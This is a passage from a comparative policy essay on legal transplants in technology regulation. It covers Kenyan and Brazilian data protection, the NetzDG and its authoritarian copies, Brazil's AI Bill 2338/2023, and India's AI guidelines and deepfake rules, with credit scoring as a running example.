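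Money and independence are harder to judge. The Kenyan data protection office's plan for 2025–2029 would cost KSh 12.6 billion, or roughly $20 million a year, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*, but a plan doesn't guarantee funding. Parliamentary committees and the Auditor General oversee the office's finances, according to ODPC's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended June 30, 2025*. This guards against misspending, but it doesn't show how the commissioner would fare in a dispute with a minister.

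Governments have also exempted some of their own work from these laws. Brazil's law does not cover public security, national defence or criminal investigation, and Kenya's exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest. The GDPR does not cover policing either, but a separate EU directive does. A country that copies only the GDPR therefore makes an incomplete transfer, because it leaves policing uncovered. India's data protection act goes further and lets the central government exempt any state body it chooses.

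Even where the law covers the state, the consequences are milder. After patient data leaked from the health department of Santa Catarina, a Brazilian state, the ANPD issued four warnings and told the department to notify the patients. Brazilian law does not let the ANPD fine public bodies.

Kenya and Brazil copied the same European model and were both labelled "unreceptive", but they got quite different results in their first five years. Kenya had a working complaints system, while Brazil's regulator mostly gave advice. Brazil's later recovery suggests that staff and autonomy explain much of the difference, and a government can supply both if it wants to.

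### The NetzDG and its copies

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as the NetzDG, is the best documented case of distortion. German ministers wanted Facebook and other platforms to remove hate speech that was already illegal, and were disappointed with the results of the platforms' voluntary promises. The law applied to platforms with more than two million registered users and set fines of up to €50 million.

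*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) identified 13 countries, plus the EU, that had adopted or proposed similar rules. A year later, its second part (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) raised the count to 25 countries plus the EU. Both reports came from Justitia, a Danish think tank that campaigns for free expression. Freedom House, the American organisation whose ratings the reports used, rated four of the 25 countries free, twelve partly free and nine not free.

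The count of 26 overstates the copying. In 14 cases, lawmakers or officials referred to Germany's NetzDG. Nigeria and Cambodia drew on Singapore's law, whose drafters had cited the German one. The other ten, including Kenya, India and Vietnam, resemble the NetzDG but have no documented connection to it. Several of the 26 were only bills.

The differences are clearest in four countries whose officials did cite Germany.

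| Law | What platforms must remove | What sets off the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Posts that German criminal law already prohibits | A complaint | 24 hours if plainly illegal, otherwise seven days |
| Venezuela, 2017 | Propaganda for war; national, racial, religious, political "or other hatred" | Publication | Six hours |
| Malaysia, 2018 | News that is wholly or partly false | A court order, or knowledge of the post | Immediately |
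| Singapore, 2019 | False statements of fact, if a minister thinks removal is in the public interest | A minister's order | Not specified |
| Turkey, 2020 | Posts that violate privacy or "personal rights", among others | A user's complaint or a court order | 48 hours |

Copies of the German law often didn't tie banned content to existing criminal law, so authorities could define "hatred" or "falsehood" however they needed. Many also gave the government more direct control over what was removed. In Germany, platforms ruled on users' complaints, and independent courts could review the decisions. In Russia and Vietnam, a government body could order removals, and Mchangama and Fiss found no independent review of its decisions.

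Authorities soon used the new powers against ordinary criticism. In the month its law passed, Malaysia convicted a man for saying in a YouTube video that police took 50 minutes to reach a shooting, when police said they took eight. In Venezuela, where the law also punishes promoting hatred with 10 to 20 years in prison, the authorities detained or imprisoned several citizens, including teenagers and journalists. One Venezuelan newspaper forbade its reporters to share political content on social networks without approval. In Turkey, courts gained the power to slow traffic by up to 90 percent for a platform that does not comply, as the digital rights group EFF (2020) explains.

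These laws had definite duties, short deadlines and heavy penalties, and the governments behind them were keen to enforce them. Judged by the five links alone, some would look stronger than the original.

The effects in Germany itself were milder, though people still dispute them. YouTube removed fewer than a quarter of the 304,425 items that users reported in the first half of 2019, and Twitter acted on about 9 percent of complaints. A study by the Centre for European Policy Studies found no excessive removal in the first six months, according to the Counter Extremism Project, which supported the law and was a partner in the study. Mchangama and Alkiviadou suspect that the law mainly pushed platforms to broaden their own content rules, which complaint figures would not show.

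Some of the copies failed or stalled for reasons that had little to do with their wording. Malaysia's parliament repealed its law in 2019 after a change of government. France's Constitutional Council struck down much of the French version in 2020, partly because it involved no judge and its short deadline would encourage platforms to delete anything doubtful. Pakistan's government promised to review its rules after Google, Facebook and others threatened to leave.

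### Would they have censored anyway?

The Counter Extremism Project calls the charge against the NetzDG "nonsensical", arguing that authoritarian governments will use any law available. This argument has considerable merit. By 2019, Freedom House had recorded nine straight years of decline in internet freedom, which began well before the German law. Turkey had already blocked several hundred thousand websites.

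Governments also had China and Russia as models. Aslan and Yilmaz conclude in *Diffusion of Digital Authoritarianism* that Turkey's controls were inspired by both, and that the impetus was domestic. AidData's *Innovators and Emulators* describes Azerbaijan copying the same two states. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of the governments in their report might have tightened their laws without Germany's example. Neither Justitia report compares countries that copied the NetzDG with similar countries that did not, so neither can show that the law increased censorship.

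The evidence does support the narrower claim that the German law gave these governments a design to copy and a respectable excuse. Members of Russia's ruling party submitted a bill citing the German law less than two weeks after Germany adopted it. A Turkish government spokesperson said that "we looked at Germany as our starting point". An excuse helps somewhat when a government wants to blunt foreign criticism, but it probably matters much less than the government's wish to censor.

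The dispute over blame hardly matters to a legislature choosing what to borrow. If those governments would have censored anyway, copying a rule from a democracy did not protect their citizens, and drafters should ask what the least scrupulous minister could do with each new power.

### What to expect of AI rules

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) see the AI Act spreading much as the GDPR did. They report that critics worry about weak enforcement and poor fit with local conditions. The record of earlier copied laws allows somewhat more specific forecasts.

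One problem with the earlier copied laws was delay. Kenya took about a year to open its regulator. Brazil took five years to impose a fine and more than seven to make its regulator autonomous. A country that passes an AI law in 2027 and builds a new authority could easily take until the early 2030s to impose its first serious penalty.

A second forecast is that some parts of the same law will go unenforced while others are misused. Duties on credit scoring impose costs on lenders and bring a minister little benefit, so if they fail, it will probably be because the regulator has no staff. Rules on AI-generated falsehoods or political deepfakes are more likely to be misused, because officials may gain from enforcing them against opponents. The provisions to check in a bill with such rules are those that set out who can order a removal, define the banned content, and determine whether a court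 can reverse the order.

The transplant study is weaker evidence because it covers entire legal systems rather than individual laws. Copying a law word for word gives little assurance that it will work. Changes that a legislature made for good local reasons, such as Kenya's compensation orders, are a better sign.

These forecasts look optimistic because an unfair AI decision is harder for the person affected to recognize than a data protection violation. Kenya's data protection regulator works largely from complaints, and a borrower who gets a threatening message knows what happened and usually who sent it. An applicant turned down by a scoring model sees only her own refusal, which may look reasonable, so she has nothing definite to complain about. An AI regulator would have to look for unfair models itself. It would need access to lenders' systems and engineers to test them, which costs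 much more than answering complaints.

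## Brazil: a European structure with added rights

Brazil still has no general AI law. Its main proposal, Bill 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. The bill takes its risk categories from the EU's AI Act and gives people more rights against AI systems than the Act does. But senators narrowed those rights before the vote, and the approved text leaves credit scoring off the list of high-risk uses. A bank's scoring software, which the Act classifies as high-risk, might therefore escape the bill's main duties.

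### From the jurists' draft to a delayed vote

Congress appointed a commission of legal experts in February 2022 to draft the law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of one of Brazil's highest courts, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led it. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the draft as *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a rival version without the chapters on individual rights, companies' internal controls and impact assessments (Mendes and Kira, 2023, *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*). Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur who wrote the committee's version, kept all three chapters but rewrote the bill several times during 2024. Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta, and Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial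 nesta terça* says Gomes changed provisions that raised costs for business. The Senate approved his text on 10 December 2024, and the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, names four senators who voted against it.

The Chamber has been slower. Its special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that had contributed to the jurists' draft. The committee's timetable set a deadline of 25 November 2025 for the report and planned a committee vote by the end of that year (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). On 9 June 2026 the report was still unfinished. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week and said he also had to talk to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). If deputies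 change the text, it returns to the Senate, so agreeing on changes in advance would save time.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026), and there was no news of a vote by early December. By then deputies had passed a different bill that could put Meta, Amazon and other large technology companies under special antitrust rules (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). A newly elected Chamber takes office in February 2027. Deputies can still change any part of the AI bill, and the Senate text is the only version that either house has approved.

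### What the Senate took from Europe

The Senate text bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on listed high-risk uses, and leaves most other systems alone. It distinguishes developers, distributors and "applicators". Developers correspond to the EU's providers, and applicators to its deployers. A bank that substantially modifies a vendor's system becomes its developer, as it would become its provider in Europe. The table compares the AI Act with the Senate text, which Gomes set out in *Complementação de Voto* a week before the vote.

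| | EU AI Act | Brazilian Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not on the list, but regulators can add it |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned for public authorities only |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in schools | High-risk |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies, lenders and a few others that deploy high-risk systems | Developers and deployers of any high-risk system |
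| Individual rights | Explanation of a high-risk decision | Explanation, challenge and human review of a high-risk decision; information and non-discrimination for every system |
| Civil liability | No rules | Rules included |
| Copyrighted training data | Developers publish a summary | Developers publish a summary, respect refusals and pay |
| Supervisor of banks' AI | Financial supervisor | Central Bank, with the data protection authority as coordinator |

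Some of the bans are weaker than they look. The text prohibits autonomous weapons, which the AI Act does not, but its first article exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. The armed forces could therefore keep developing such weapons, and the ban would mainly affect the police and private owners.

The text also bans real-time biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that recognise faces, with four exceptions. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's permission, to search for victims and missing people, to catch someone committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to find fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. The exception for arrest warrants could permit most of what the ban forbids, because a camera system has to check every face in a crowd to find one wanted person. Pacheco's bill required both a specific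 federal law and a judge's authorisation in an individual prosecution. The wider exceptions will probably affect Black people more than others. According to Mendes and Kira, 90 percent of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black.

Another ban seems to conflict with the high-risk list. It prohibits software that uses someone's character or past behaviour to assess whether that person will commit a crime. But the list includes systems that authorities use to predict offences from personal profiles, which implies that these systems are lawful. Judges would have to decide which systems are banned and which are allowed as high-risk.

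### What Brazil added

The bill's impact assessment covers more companies than the European one, which exempts most private deployers other than lenders. Under the Senate text, a developer or deployer that puts any high-risk system on the market must assess its risks and benefits for fundamental rights, propose ways to reduce the harm, and judge whether those measures work. Developers must share the result with the regulator for their sector. The conclusions become public, apart from trade secrets (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*). Publishing them could matter a lot where regulators have few staff, because journalists and consumer groups can read them too.

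The main addition is a chapter on rights. People affected by any AI system have a right to know they are dealing with one, a right to privacy, and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also demand an explanation, challenge the decision and ask a human to review it. Of these three, the AI Act includes only the right to an explanation.

These rights have limits. Trade secrets can restrict an explanation. A company can do without human oversight if it proves that oversight would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then use an effective alternative. The 2023 draft allowed a company to refuse a human review only if the review was impossible. A lender that handles a million applications a year could easily argue that human oversight would take disproportionate effort.

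The bill also contains rules on civil liability, meaning who has to pay for damage, which the AI Act leaves to other laws. The jurists' draft covered both the supplier and the operator of a system, and the Senate kept liability rules in the bill. People harmed by an AI system could claim damages even if the regulator had no time to pursue their case.

Finally, the bill would make AI developers pay for the copyrighted works they use to train their systems. Developers would have to publish a summary of those works, and copyright owners could refuse to allow their use. Research institutions, museums, libraries and schools would be exempt if they obtained the works lawfully and had no commercial purpose. The payment requirement does little to prevent unfair loan decisions or wrongful arrests, but it won the bill support from artists including the actress Fernanda Torres and the musicians Chico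 Buarque and Caetano Veloso, who signed a letter to the senators. The requirement also gives large AI developers a financial reason to oppose the bill, which probably hasn't helped it in the Chamber.

### What the Senate removed

Zanatta and Rielli, who both worked at Data Privacy Brasil and supported the bill, report that in late 2024 Gomes granted a request from the National Confederation of Industry to remove provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. They say he also rejected amendments that would have guaranteed human review of automated disciplinary decisions and dismissals. The text now directs public authorities to develop guidelines on AI and work, but that provision sets no specific rule for employers to follow.

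Gomes also took internet platforms off the high-risk list a week before the vote. He called the entry too generic and said that the bill must never restrict freedom of expression. The EU's AI Act doesn't list social media recommendation systems as high-risk either, but Mendes and Kira point out that this is because another law, the Digital Services Act, already covers the risks of large platforms. When they wrote, Brazil had no comparable law and its bill on platforms had stalled. Brazil has since begun to enforce a child protection law, which covers part of the gap. The omission still resembles an incomplete transfer, because Brazil's list has the same gap as the EU's but Brazil has no full equivalent of the Digital Services Act.

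Two days after Gomes published that version, the committee approved it with further cuts. Regulators could no longer classify a system as high-risk for endangering "information integrity" or the democratic process. A new article allowed only a specific law to regulate the circulation of online content. The copies of Germany's NetzDG are a fairly good argument for this particular cut, although Data Privacy Brasil had opposed efforts to dilute the bill. A power to restrict systems that endanger the integrity of information is vague enough for an unscrupulous government to use against its critics.

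In the same version, the committee also dropped a requirement that developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or video, identify and reduce foreseeable risks before releasing a product. This deletion is harder to defend because the requirement gave officials no power over anyone's speech.

The Senate also made the first step of the procedure optional. The 2023 draft required every supplier to assess its system's risk before putting it on sale, and to keep a record even if it found that the system was not high-risk. Under the Senate text, a company "may" do this. Companies that do so receive benefits such as priority treatment in later procedures, and regulators can still request an assessment or reclassify a system. But regulators can use these powers only if they know the system exists, and companies that want to avoid notice have little reason to volunteer an assessment.

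### A refused loan under the Senate text

Pacheco's bill listed as high-risk any system that assesses people's capacity to take on debt or sets their credit rating. The Senate text doesn't list these systems. Gomes explains in detail why he removed internet platforms but doesn't mention credit, so the entry had probably disappeared in an earlier version. When he presented the final text, he stressed that Febraban, the banks' federation, supported it. The missing entry and Febraban's support are consistent with lobbying by banks but don't prove it.

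Credit scoring might still count as high-risk under another entry, which covers systems used to decide who can have public and private services "considered essential". A rejected applicant's lawyer would argue that credit is essential. The bank's lawyer would reply that the 2023 draft listed essential services and credit separately, and that the Senate kept only the entry on essential services.

The Central Bank could settle whether lending software is high-risk, because the bill lets each sector's regulator draw up the precise list of high-risk uses for its market. It would first have to consult the public, including the affected businesses, and analyse the rule's likely effects. It would also have to plan a transition period for any new high-risk use. Until then, a lender could assume that its software wasn't high-risk, so the steps that depend on that classification wouldn't begin.

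This gap harms borrowers more than it would have under the 2023 draft, which granted rights to explanation and review whether or not a system was on the high-risk list. Under that draft, anyone affected by an AI system could ask for an explanation, which the company had to give within fifteen days, or thirty in complex cases. Anyone whose interests a decision significantly affected could contest it and request a human review. The Senate text reserves these rights for high-risk systems and replaces the fifteen-day deadline with a "reasonable" period. If credit scoring stays off the list, a borrower who is refused credit has only the general rights and those in older laws. Brazil's data protection law lets her request a review of a fully automated credit decision, but it doesn't require a human to carry out the review.

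The wording of her general right to protection against discrimination also changed. Suppose a scoring model marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and this mostly excludes poor Black borrowers. Under the 2023 draft, a neutral-looking criterion that put a group at a disadvantage was indirect discrimination unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. The draft also named geographic origin, race and socioeconomic class among the protected characteristics. The Senate text drops these examples and counts the disadvantage as discrimination only if the criterion is itself "abusive or unlawful". Instead of the lender having to justify the criterion, the borrower would apparently have to show that it was abusive, which is difficult when she can't see the model.

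If the Central Bank did list credit scoring, the obligations that follow would be fairly strong. The lending bank would have to check its system's accuracy, look for discriminatory results, reduce any bias it found, and record how humans oversaw the decisions. The AI Act gives most of the testing to the developer, whereas the Brazilian bill also makes the deployer responsible for it. This is a sensible adaptation for a country that buys software from abroad, because Brazilian courts can reach the bank even when they can't reach its vendor. The vendor would have to provide information and technical access, within the limits of trade secrecy.

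The duties are loosely worded, however. Companies need only make "reasonable efforts" to reach "appropriate" levels of reliability, and regulators can relax or waive the duties in some cases. Brazil would have to write the kind of detailed standards that Europe is still waiting for.

A lender that broke the rules could be fined up to R$50 million per infraction, the same ceiling as in the data protection law. People could also sue, individually or as a group. Collective suits are particularly useful for credit scoring because an association can compare hundreds of members' refusals and find a pattern.

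### The supervisor

In 2024 senators gave up the idea of a single AI authority and chose a network of existing regulators, called the SIA. Business groups preferred this because it avoided concentrating power in a new agency. The ANPD, the data protection authority, would coordinate the network. The Central Bank and the regulators for telecoms, health products, aviation and electricity would supervise AI in their own markets, where their technical rules would prevail. A council of regulators and a committee of scientists would advise the regulators and help them work together.

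Zanatta and Rielli contrast this with the EU's "centralizing model". The difference is small for credit scoring, since the EU also leaves banks to their financial supervisors. ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, notes that both the American and European approaches leave room for sector regulation, especially in finance. Central Bank inspectors already know the banks, unlike the staff of any new AI agency.

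The ANPD would have considerable powers on paper. It could order impact assessments and set the procedure for them, decide what information companies must publish, and reclassify a system after hearing the company. It would also regulate any economic activity that has no regulator of its own. This role, which Gomes calls residual, could become the largest part of its work. Brazil has no dedicated regulator for recruitment software, for example, and a shop that sells on instalments may be outside the Central Bank's remit.

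The ANPD has 200 permanent specialists, roughly one for every million Brazilians, and they already have two other laws to enforce. Any extra posts are meant for child protection, and the agency's new financial autonomy protects it from a hostile minister but doesn't provide money for AI work. With these resources, it could probably coordinate other regulators and write guidance, but it would need engineers and a separate budget to inspect even a useful sample of the country's hiring systems.

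The SIA may depend on a second bill. By May 2026 the executive had proposed a companion bill to create it (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). If Congress passed the main bill but delayed the companion bill, companies would have duties before they had a functioning supervisor. Data Privacy Brasil seems to consider supervision the part most in need of work, since its proposals for redrafting the bill give the SIA by far the longest chapter.

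### Is the bill a transplant?

Mendes and Kira argue that the bill combines risk categories with enforceable rights, and that its drafters had Brazilian inequality in mind. They reject the view that it is a legal transplant or merely a reflection of the Brussels effect. Mendes helped lead the commission, so she has first-hand knowledge but is also defending her own work. Okolo and Raji report that critics of laws modelled on the AI Act expect weak enforcement and a poor fit with local conditions.

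Mendes and Kira are mainly interested in where the ideas came from, while the critics are mainly interested in whether anybody will enforce them. Whether a law is home-grown or copied doesn't determine whether it has enough inspectors.

Mendes and Kira are roughly half right about the bill's origins. They concede that it "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects", including much of the high-risk list. Dolowitz and Marsh would call this combination, since the drafters joined parts of one foreign law to material from elsewhere. But the rights that distinguish the bill from the AI Act are not entirely Brazilian inventions, because the GDPR already lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention. The bill goes beyond the GDPR by extending these rights to decisions that software only recommends.

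Their argument also concerned the 2023 bill. The Senate has since tied the most useful rights to the high-risk list, so the bill now depends more heavily on the part that most resembles Europe's. The value of those rights will depend on what regulators include in their lists.

Critics have the better case on enforcement, though an enforcement gap is not inevitable. The bill improves on a plain copy of the AI Act by using existing regulators and letting people sue without waiting for them. Its weakness on credit scoring is that the Senate did not classify it as high-risk, so even an excellent Central Bank inspector couldn't enforce high-risk duties against it.

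Some business commentators object for a different reason. The piece in Jornal Empresas e Negócios warns that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less predictable. This risk is plausible when several regulators can each write their own list, and it results partly from the sectoral approach that businesses asked for.

### Courts that didn't wait for Congress

While the bill was pending, two judicial bodies wrote binding AI rules under powers they already had. The National Council of Justice, which oversees how Brazil's courts are run, adopted Resolution 615/2025 on the courts' own use of AI. The resolution sorts judicial uses by risk, bans some, and leaves the judge responsible for the decision. The Superior Electoral Court, which organises elections and rules on disputes about them, adopted Resolution 23.755/2026 for this year's campaign. Before the 2024 municipal elections,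 the court had already banned deepfakes in campaigning and required labels on AI-generated material. In July, Startupi described the electoral court's demands on companies as immediate and severe, while the general law was still pending.

Both bodies could move quickly because they already had most of what they needed. The council has authority over the courts it regulates. The electoral court has judges across the country, a fixed election date, and the power to order content removed and punish candidates. Neither needed Congress to create an agency, and each dealt with a narrow set of problems it knew well. Pritchett and colleagues warned against giving a new organisation too much to do too early, and these bodies largely avoided this.

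Adopting rules quickly doesn't show that they work, however. A resolution can bind every judge in Brazil and still do little to stop one from pasting a case file into a chatbot. The electoral court also writes its rules, enforces them and hears the disputes, and the copies of the NetzDG showed how important independent review of removal orders is. The court is independent of the government, so this arrangement is much safer than Singapore's, where a minister can order a post removed. But a candidate who thinks the court has gone too far has few places to appeal.

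This route also reaches only the areas that an existing body controls. The council can't help someone rejected by a private employer's software. Congress may cover such cases piece by piece. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a separate consumer bill with a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. The Central Bank is in much the same position on bank loans as the two judicial bodies, since it has inspectors and authority over lenders. It could probably require banks to test their scoring models for unfair results without waiting for Congress to vote on Bill 2338.

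## India: guidelines instead of an AI act

Unlike Brazil, India decided against a general AI law. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that leave AI to existing laws and regulators and mostly ask companies for voluntary measures. It has since imposed binding rules on AI-generated images, audio and video. In October 2026 the minister responsible for AI said India needed a law after all.

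### The permit rule of March 2024

India's first move was stricter than anything the EU requires of an ordinary chatbot. On 1 March 2024, seven weeks before a general election began, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) advised online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*, 2024). MeitY also told platforms to guard against bias and against algorithms that favour particular positions or ideas (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024).

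The ministry hadn't defined "untested", so it was unclear what would trigger the permit rule. It was also unclear which companies the rule bound, because the minister's later comments didn't match the text, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Experts warned that the rule would stifle startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that required neither permission nor status reports but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

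Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign that the government is nimble. The reversal was certainly quick, and the permits would probably have protected few people, because officials had no agreed way to tell a tested model from an untested one. But the ministry didn't replace the permits with a duty to test.

### The Guidelines of November 2025

A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the next attempt after an earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 submissions. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven principles, or "sutras": trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee adapted them from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of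 India (RBI). Under the third principle, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal.

The committee rejected a new statute partly because it thought existing law could deal with many of the risks. For instance, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act already apply to impersonation with deepfakes. The committee also cited limited regulatory capacity and feared that heavy rules would burden a young industry. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which comes close to rejecting the March 2024 advisory.

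The committee did find gaps in Indian law. It wanted a review of the ban on telling parents the sex of a foetus, which is meant to prevent sex-selective abortion, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex. European drafters would be unlikely to list this risk. The committee also wanted to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000, whose definition of "intermediary" covers everything from telecoms companies to cyber cafes. The Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, but the committee doubted that this protection extends to many systems that generate content themselves.

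For most other risks the committee relied on voluntary codes, self-certification and "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into software. One Indian system, for example, releases a person's financial data only with an electronic token that records her consent. The committee conceded that a similar system for AI training would do little to control what a model does after training.

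It proposed three bodies to support the existing regulators:

- An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries.
- A committee of technical and policy experts would advise the group.
- The AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up, would test systems, draft standards and advise regulators.

The institute deals most directly with safety, but the committee gave it no power to demand access to a company's model or stop the model's release. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in almost every evaluation body they surveyed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

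The Guidelines aren't law, so they can't forbid anyone to deploy an AI system. The committee recommended that India develop a way to classify risks and suggested that high-risk uses in health or finance "may require additional safeguards", but it didn't list the high-risk uses. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) therefore overstated the Guidelines' force when it said in a press release that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems".

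In April 2026 the government set up the coordinating body as the AI Governance and Economic Group. The committee had wanted the government's chief scientific adviser to chair it and regulators such as the RBI to be members. Instead, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is the chair, and IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists only ministers, officials and government advisers as members.

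### What India borrowed anyway

India rejected the AI Act but still drew on foreign models. The Guidelines' definition of a deepfake matches the AI Act's word for word. Their definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, which the EU also adapted. India's AI Safety Institute shares its name and much of its role with earlier bodies in Britain and the United States, and the committee wanted it to represent India in their international network.

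India's overall design most resembles Britain's. In an annex on other countries, the committee described the British approach as a set of core principles that existing sector regulators put into practice, a description that nearly fits its own proposal. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms, India combined parts from several places and drew a negative lesson from Europe. It took definitions and institutions but left out Europe's high-risk duties, conformity assessment and fines.

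### Binding rules on synthetic media

India's most important binding rules on AI so far concern AI-generated content. MeitY amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called this an "aggressive timeline" in its *Summary Note* (2026). The amendment covers audio and visual material created or altered by computer that appears real, but excludes routine editing and good-faith educational or design work.

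DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) explains that services that let people make or spread such material must label it prominently and remove it when people misuse it. They must also embed data that helps investigators trace it, where possible. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to fill 10 percent of an image, but the final rules only require it to be prominent. A platform that disobeys can lose its protection from liability for users' posts, which is a serious threat to a company that carries millions of posts a day. All five links are present, and the labelling duty took effect more than five months before the EU's transparency duties.

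A minister told Parliament in August that the same amendment cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful material after an official notice from 36 hours to three, and that they must deal with complaints about nudity or impersonation within two hours (IANS, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). The three-hour limit applies to unlawful material in general, so an amendment about deepfakes also lets officials get other posts removed faster.

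India's three-hour removal deadline is half as long as the one in Venezuela's hatred law, and both courts and government authorities can trigger it. A notice must give reasons, but Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, notes that platforms and users have little chance to challenge it before the post is removed. Singh also expects platforms to rely more on automated removal, which can delete satire and political commentary along with deepfakes. The rules protect people well against fake intimate images, which need to be removed quickly, but for political speech they risk the same distortion seen in the copies of the NetzDG.

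In August the ministry was considering a further rule that would require platforms to follow its advisories, guidelines and clarifications or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Under such a rule, an advisory like the one from March 2024 would bind platforms as soon as the ministry issued it, without a vote in Parliament.

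### A data protection law with parts missing

India borrowed more directly from Europe in data protection. In 2018 an expert committee drafted a bill that resembled the GDPR. The government withdrew a later version in 2022, and Parliament passed a much shorter law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023.

| Element of the GDPR | India's 2023 Act |
|---|---|
| Notice, consent, and rights to see, correct and erase data | Kept, with exceptions |
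| Reach over foreign companies that serve people in the country | Kept |
| Fines | Kept, up to ₹2.5 billion (under $30 million) instead of a share of turnover |
| Impact assessments for risky processing | Only for large or sensitive data users that the government designates |
| Extra protection for data such as health and ethnicity | Dropped |
| Right to contest certain fully automated decisions | Dropped |
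| Compensation for the person harmed | Dropped |
| Independent regulator | Replaced by a board whose members the central government appoints |

For AI, the most serious loss is the right to contest automated decisions. The Act does require companies to keep personal data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. This helps a borrower whose file shows a debt she has already repaid, but not one whose file is correct and who is assessed by an unfair model.

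The government issued detailed rules under the Act in November 2025. They require the designated companies to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. This is the closest that the Act or its rules come to the EU AI Act's duty to test. But the rules don't say what the check involves, and most of the Act's duties aren't due to start until May 2027.

The state can avoid the Act's requirements in several ways. The central government can exempt a whole public body by notification on grounds such as security or public order, without showing that each use of the data is necessary. Authorities can process data without consent to provide benefits, licences and other services, and much of the Act doesn't apply when they investigate crime.

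These exemptions weaken the Act where people have least choice, because a poor family can't switch ration offices the way a customer can leave a lending app. Officials in the state of Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards after the state relied on computer analysis to find ineligible households. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check those cancellations on the ground. The families got this remedy through constitutional litigation, which is slow and which most people can't afford. The 2023 Act would help them little, because the state doesn't need their consent and the Act gives them no right to challenge an automated decision.

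### A refused loan in India

Suppose a bank in Pune uses credit-scoring software that marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. No Indian law classifies the software as high-risk, but the bank's duties as a lender apply whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision.

Some of these duties are useful. Under the RBI's fair practices code, banks must not discriminate by sex, caste or religion, and must give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. A rejected Indian borrower is therefore already entitled to part of the explanation that the AI Act will guarantee only from December 2027. She can also ask for the credit report the bank used and have errors corrected. If the bank lends through an app, the RBI's digital lending rules make the bank answerable for what the app company does. They also forbid the app to browse her phone's contacts, a protection that would have helped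 Mulla Pride's borrowers in Kenya.

The duty to look for unfair patterns is much weaker. The code forbids discrimination by caste, but it doesn't require banks to test whether a neutral factor such as a postcode excludes mostly lower-caste applicants. In 2024 the RBI proposed that lenders validate their credit models, including those they buy from vendors. Validation would reveal that a model predicts defaults badly, but a model that predicts them reasonably well can still treat a group unfairly.

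The vendor has no direct duty to the borrower or the RBI. This may matter less than it seems, because the RBI can press the bank to demand documents from the vendor, and a vendor that wants Indian customers has to cooperate.

The RBI is a stronger regulator than any new AI agency would be. It inspects and fines banks, and can cancel a finance company's registration. But the committee whose principles the Guidelines adapted recommended a "tolerant" stance towards lenders' first or one-off AI errors. That is reasonable for an honest mistake, but one error in a scoring model can affect thousands of applicants before anyone notices.

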